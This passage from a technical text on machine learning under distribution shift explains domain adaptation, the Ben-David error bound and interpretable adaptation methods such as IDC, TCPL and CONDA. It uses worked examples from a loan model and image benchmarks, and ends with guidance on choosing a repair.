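Editing and retraining usually need target labels, or at least someone who knows which concepts matter. Domain adaptation tries to manage with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. A common approach is to align the two datasets, so that a network computes similar features for both. The network can minimize a statistical distance such as MMD, or it can train against a domain classifier:

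$$\min_{F,\,C}\;\max_{D}\;\; L_{\text{source}}(C \circ F) - L_{\text{domain}}(D \circ F)$$

F computes the features, C predicts the labels and D is the domain classifier. L_source is the prediction loss on labelled source data, and L_domain is D's loss. F learns features that are hard for D to classify by domain, as in DANN, the network that Cai and colleagues tested on satellite images.

Another approach is to train the model further on pseudo-labels, which are its own most confident predictions on the target data. This can reinforce its mistakes. If the lender turned each prediction above 0.5 into the pseudo-label "repaid", every low-income worker would count as having repaid, and the retrained tree would predict a higher chance of repayment for the group whose repayment had fallen. A higher confidence threshold would exclude these applicants, but then the tree would learn nothing new about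 them.

### A bound on the target error

In 2010 Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that explains what alignment can and cannot do. Let ε_P(h) and ε_Q(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on the source and the target. Then

$$\varepsilon_Q(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_P(h) + d(P,Q) + \lambda$$

The rate at which two classifiers disagree can differ between the source and the target. The divergence d(P, Q) is the largest such difference across all pairs of classifiers the model could learn. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single classifier can achieve.

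The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier with the smallest sum.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree.
2. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus d(P, Q).
3. On the source, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the bound.

For the lender's decisions, the source error is 0.23 and the divergence is 0.30. The best single rule for both periods rejects low-income workers. Its errors, 0.29 on the source and 0.30 on the target, add up to a λ of 0.59. The bound is 0.23 + 0.30 + 0.59 = 1.12, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The actual target error is 0.42. The bound is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting performance.

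Alignment reduces the divergence but can increase λ. Suppose half the images in each dataset show cats and half show dogs. A network gives source cats the feature value 0 and source dogs the value 1, but gives target dogs 0 and target cats 1. The feature distributions are identical, so no domain classifier can distinguish them and the divergence is 0. A classifier using this feature can have a source error of 0 yet get every target image wrong. The bound still holds because the source and target errors of any such classifier sum to 1, which makes λ equal to 1.

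Differences in class frequency can force such errors. Suppose half the source images are cats, but only 20% of the target images are. A classifier with no source errors labels half the source images as cats. If the features are perfectly aligned, it also labels half the target images as cats, so at least 30% of its target predictions are wrong.

An operator cannot measure λ without target labels. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the bound to concept detectors trained on a separate collection of images. It assumes that λ is negligible if a concept has the same meaning in both collections, and uses the divergence to estimate how unfaithful the detectors are. This assumption may be too optimistic. Even if "striped" means the same thing in photographs and drawings, a simple detector may need a different rule for each, which would make λ large.

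### Tracing a prediction to source examples

Since a low divergence doesn't rule out mismatched classes, it would help to see what an adapted model has matched. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Cross-Domain Recognition with Interpretable Deep Classifier*, built a classifier (IDC) that justifies each target prediction with source images. For each class, it stores the features of many source images, along with a learned score for how well each image represents the class. To classify a new image, IDC finds the K most similar stored images in each class and computes

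$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} v_i\, s_i(x)$$

where v_i is the learned score of a stored image and s_i(x) is its similarity to x, from 0 to 1. If K is 2, the similarities are 0.9 and 0.8, and the scores are 1 and 0.5, the result is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65. The model predicts the class with the highest result. The feature network trains against a domain classifier in the usual way.

The design had almost no effect on accuracy. On Office-Home, which contains 65 kinds of object in four visual styles, IDC was 68.9% accurate, compared with 69.1% for an ordinary final layer. With a stronger adaptation method, IDC was 73.1% accurate and the ordinary layer 73.0%.

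Besides showing pictures, the researchers ran two tests on VisDA, which has 152,000 computer-generated source images and 55,000 real target images. In the first, the classifier could decline to answer. When it answered only for the 10% of images with the highest scores, IDC was more than 10% better than an ordinary classifier with calibrated confidence. In the second, they used IDC to rank source images by their importance to the target data and retrained an adaptation model on the highest-ranked ones. Training on the top 0.1% gave 76.0% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for a random 0.1% and 71.4% for the full set.

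These tests show that IDC's scores are informative, but not that the displayed images explain individual predictions. The selection result also depends on the dataset. A random 0.5% of the VisDA images already gave 71.3%, so most of them were redundant. On Office-Home, the best 10% of images gave only 56.9%, and about 60% were needed to beat the full set. IDC doesn't reduce the need for labelled data either, because it has to train on the source data before it can rank the images.

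A user would see only a few of the stored images behind a prediction, whereas on VisDA, IDC averages over 64 images per class. The similarities also come from a network that is not interpretable. The examples can make a mistake look reasonable. When IDC misclassified a white car photographed from above, it displayed source images of similar-looking skateboards.

### Prototypes shared by source and target

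*Learning Transferable Conceptual Prototypes for Interpretable Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Gao, Ma and Xu, 2023) uses prototypes of image parts rather than whole images, which don't show which part of an object the model matched. The model, TCPL, learns several prototypes for each class, and training pulls matching parts of source and target images toward them. TCPL then replaces each prototype with the most similar real image patch, which a person can look at.

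TCPL finds the part of a new image that best matches each prototype, multiplies the similarity by the prototype's weight and adds up the results for each class. In one picture of a horse, a leg matched a prototype with a similarity of 4.30. The prototype's weight was 0.95, so the match contributed 4.09 of the 38.6 points for "horse".

TCPL also uses the prototypes to choose pseudo-labels. It makes altered copies of each target image and accepts the predicted class only if three conditions hold:

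- The model's confidence is above 0.97 for the copies.
- Most copies get the same predicted class as the original.
- For most copies, the most similar prototype belongs to that class.

The model was more accurate than earlier adaptation methods, most of them black boxes.

| Benchmark | TCPL | Best earlier method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 74.3% | 73.0% |
| VisDA, smaller network | 82.1% | 80.6% |
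| VisDA, larger network | 87.8% | 86.5% |
| DomainNet (345 classes, six styles) | 28.4% | 27.2% |

Much of the gain came from the pseudo-labels. On Office-Home, accuracy was 71.0% without them, 72.8% with only the confidence condition and 74.3% with all three conditions. Using the prototype condition alone lowered accuracy to 65.1%, so matching a prototype is weak evidence that a label is right.

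Gao and colleagues evaluate the explanations only with pictures. Some show the same part, such as an aircraft's fuselage, in both datasets. The accuracy scores do not measure how often such matches are correct, or whether people can use them to find errors.

Xiao, Ding and Liu (2023), in *Visualizing Transferred Knowledge*, explain an existing adaptation model instead of building a new one. They freeze a trained DANN and learn ten prototypes per class from its source features. A second classifier, the surrogate, uses these prototypes to imitate DANN's predictions and probabilities, including its mistakes. The surrogate's accuracy was 63.0% on Office-Home, compared with 63.2% for DANN, and 54.0% on a larger benchmark, compared with 58.2%. How often the two make the same prediction would be a better measure of agreement than accuracy, because equally accurate models can be wrong about different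 images.

Their most informative result is a failed transfer from product photographs to clip art. Although DANN had aligned the features, the surrogate correctly classified 100% of the sinks in photographs but only 2.4% of those in clip art. For flowers, the figures were 99% and 89%. The flower prototypes matched petals and stems in both styles. The sink prototypes matched the sink's edge and hose in the photographs, but often matched background areas in the clip art.

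Xiao and colleagues then removed the most important prototypes one at a time. For flowers, accuracy fell similarly in both datasets, as expected if predictions in both depend on the same parts. For sinks, the two accuracy curves were only weakly related. This test gives the pictures some quantitative support, although it covers only four classes in two transfers and needs target labels. An operator with those labels could find the failure more simply by measuring accuracy for each class, then use the prototypes to investigate its cause.

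### Adapting a concept bottleneck

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, propose a method, CONDA, that adapts a bottleneck without target labels. They distinguish three faults. The concept scores may react to irrelevant changes such as noise, the final layer may rely on concepts whose link to the label has changed, or the model may lack a concept it needs. CONDA has a step for each:

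1. **Align the concept scores.** It adjusts the concept directions so that target images score like source images of the same class.
2. **Adapt the final layer.** It refits the concept weights to pseudo-labels, with a penalty that keeps most weights small.
3. **Add concepts.** It learns a few new directions, with a penalty for overlap with the old ones.

The pseudo-labels come from two other classifiers that use the same pretrained features. One is a zero-shot classifier, which compares the image with the class names, and the other is a linear probe trained on the source data. For each image, CONDA uses the prediction with the higher confidence.

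CONDA's first step requires the mean and spread of each class's concept scores in the source data. Suppose there is one concept, and its scores have a mean of 2 for waterbirds and −2 for land birds, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A target image with the pseudo-label "waterbird" scores 0.5, so its squared distance is 2.25 from the waterbird mean and 6.25 from the land bird mean. CONDA changes the concept direction to reduce the ratio of the first distance to the second. If the score rose to 1.5, the distances would be 0.25 and 12.25. If the pseudo-label is wrong, the same step moves the score toward the wrong class.

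The table gives the average accuracy across classes on the target data, before and after adaptation, for a bottleneck with a general bank of named concepts and one with concepts learned from the data.

| Target data | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Named concepts | Learned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on changed backgrounds | 61.1% | 54.1% | 32.0% to 60.7% | 45.0% to 61.1% |
| Objects in new contexts (Metashift) | 94.7% | 80.4% | 84.5% to 93.7% | 90.5% to 93.8% |
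| Tissue slides from new hospitals | 84.6% | 93.7% | 89.7% to 91.2% | 95.0% to 92.5% |
| Corrupted pictures, 10 classes | 66.7% | 84.1% | 82.6% to 84.4% | 89.8% to 85.1% |
| Corrupted pictures, 100 classes | 51.9% | 55.3% | 51.5% to 53.9% | 72.3% to 70.8% |

Without adaptation, the accuracy of the bottleneck with named concepts fell from 97.8% on the source birds to 32.0% on the target birds, worse than random guessing. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 54.1%. Both had relied on the background, but the bottleneck had no bird-related concepts to use instead.

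CONDA seems to move a model's accuracy toward that of its pseudo-labels. In all ten comparisons, it helped when the bottleneck was less accurate than the better of the two labelling classifiers, and hurt when the bottleneck was more accurate. The same pattern holds for a third kind of bottleneck in the study. An operator should therefore compare the bottleneck with both classifiers on a small labelled target sample before adapting it.

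The most useful step depended on the shift. Aligning the concept scores was the most useful step for corrupted pictures and tissue slides, and on the corrupted pictures it worked better alone than with the other steps. For changed backgrounds, adapting only the final layer did about as well as the full method. An operator could therefore diagnose the shift to decide which part of the model to change.

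After adaptation to the new backgrounds, the model treated land-related concepts as evidence for "waterbird". Choi and colleagues present this as a successful adjustment to the target data, and the adapted explanations do describe what the model now relies on. But the model has replaced one misleading cue with its opposite and would fail again if the backgrounds changed back. Retraining on bird concepts alone is a safer repair. CONDA partly shifted toward bird concepts, since an automatic labelling method identified three of its five new concepts as feathers, wings and beaks.

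The first step also changes the direction behind each named concept, so its old name may no longer fit. Before relying on the names, an operator should check which target images now score highest for each concept.

*Tree of Concepts* (2026), meant for clinical data that keep changing, avoids this problem by keeping the concepts fixed. The leaves of a decision tree define the concepts, a neural network estimates which leaf a patient belongs to, and a final layer predicts the outcome from the leaf. When the relation between leaves and outcomes changes, only the final layer needs an update. The lender's correction from 0.6 to 0.4 is such an update. But fixed leaves cannot represent a new distinction. If repayment now depends on rent, the lender can correct the average for low-income workers but can't separate those with high rents from those with low rents.

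### Choosing a response

Before changing the model, an operator should rule out a fault in the data pipeline. The error decomposition, the available labels and the model's structure then narrow the choice of changes.

| Response | Diagnosis that supports it | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the source data and refit | The mix of cases changed, outcomes for each kind of case did not, and the model fits some common target cases badly | All common target cases also occur in the source |
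| Edit part of the model | Target labels or expert knowledge show that a readable part is wrong | Errors in every group after refitting the rest |
| Adapt without target labels | The inputs look different, but the labels mean the same and class frequencies are similar | Accuracy for each class on a small labelled sample |
| Retrain on target labels | The relation changed in many places, or the model needs a new feature | Errors on held-out target data, and new explanations |
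| Withdraw the model | Errors are too costly and no repair has passed its check, or many cases have no source counterpart | Whether the replacement procedure makes fewer errors |

Even a small labelled sample can reveal a serious failure. Twenty labelled clip-art sinks would have been enough to show that DANN's transfer had failed for that class. Users can also withdraw a model from only some cases. If self-employed people start to apply and the source data contains none, the lender can send those applications to a loan officer and keep using the tree for everyone else.

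For the original loan shift, the diagnosis supports editing the tree, since neither reweighting nor adaptation without labels would correct the prediction for low-income workers. Suppose the 200 new applicants include 120 low-income workers, and 48 of them repay. The observed repayment rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 49%, so the old prediction of 60% is clearly too high. With the prediction changed to 40%, the tree would reject these workers, and its error rate across all 200 applicants would fall from 42% to 30%.

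If the edit leads the lender to reject all low-income workers, the lender will also stop collecting repayment data on them and won't notice if their repayment rate recovers. Approving a small random share of them would continue to provide data, although some of those loans would default.
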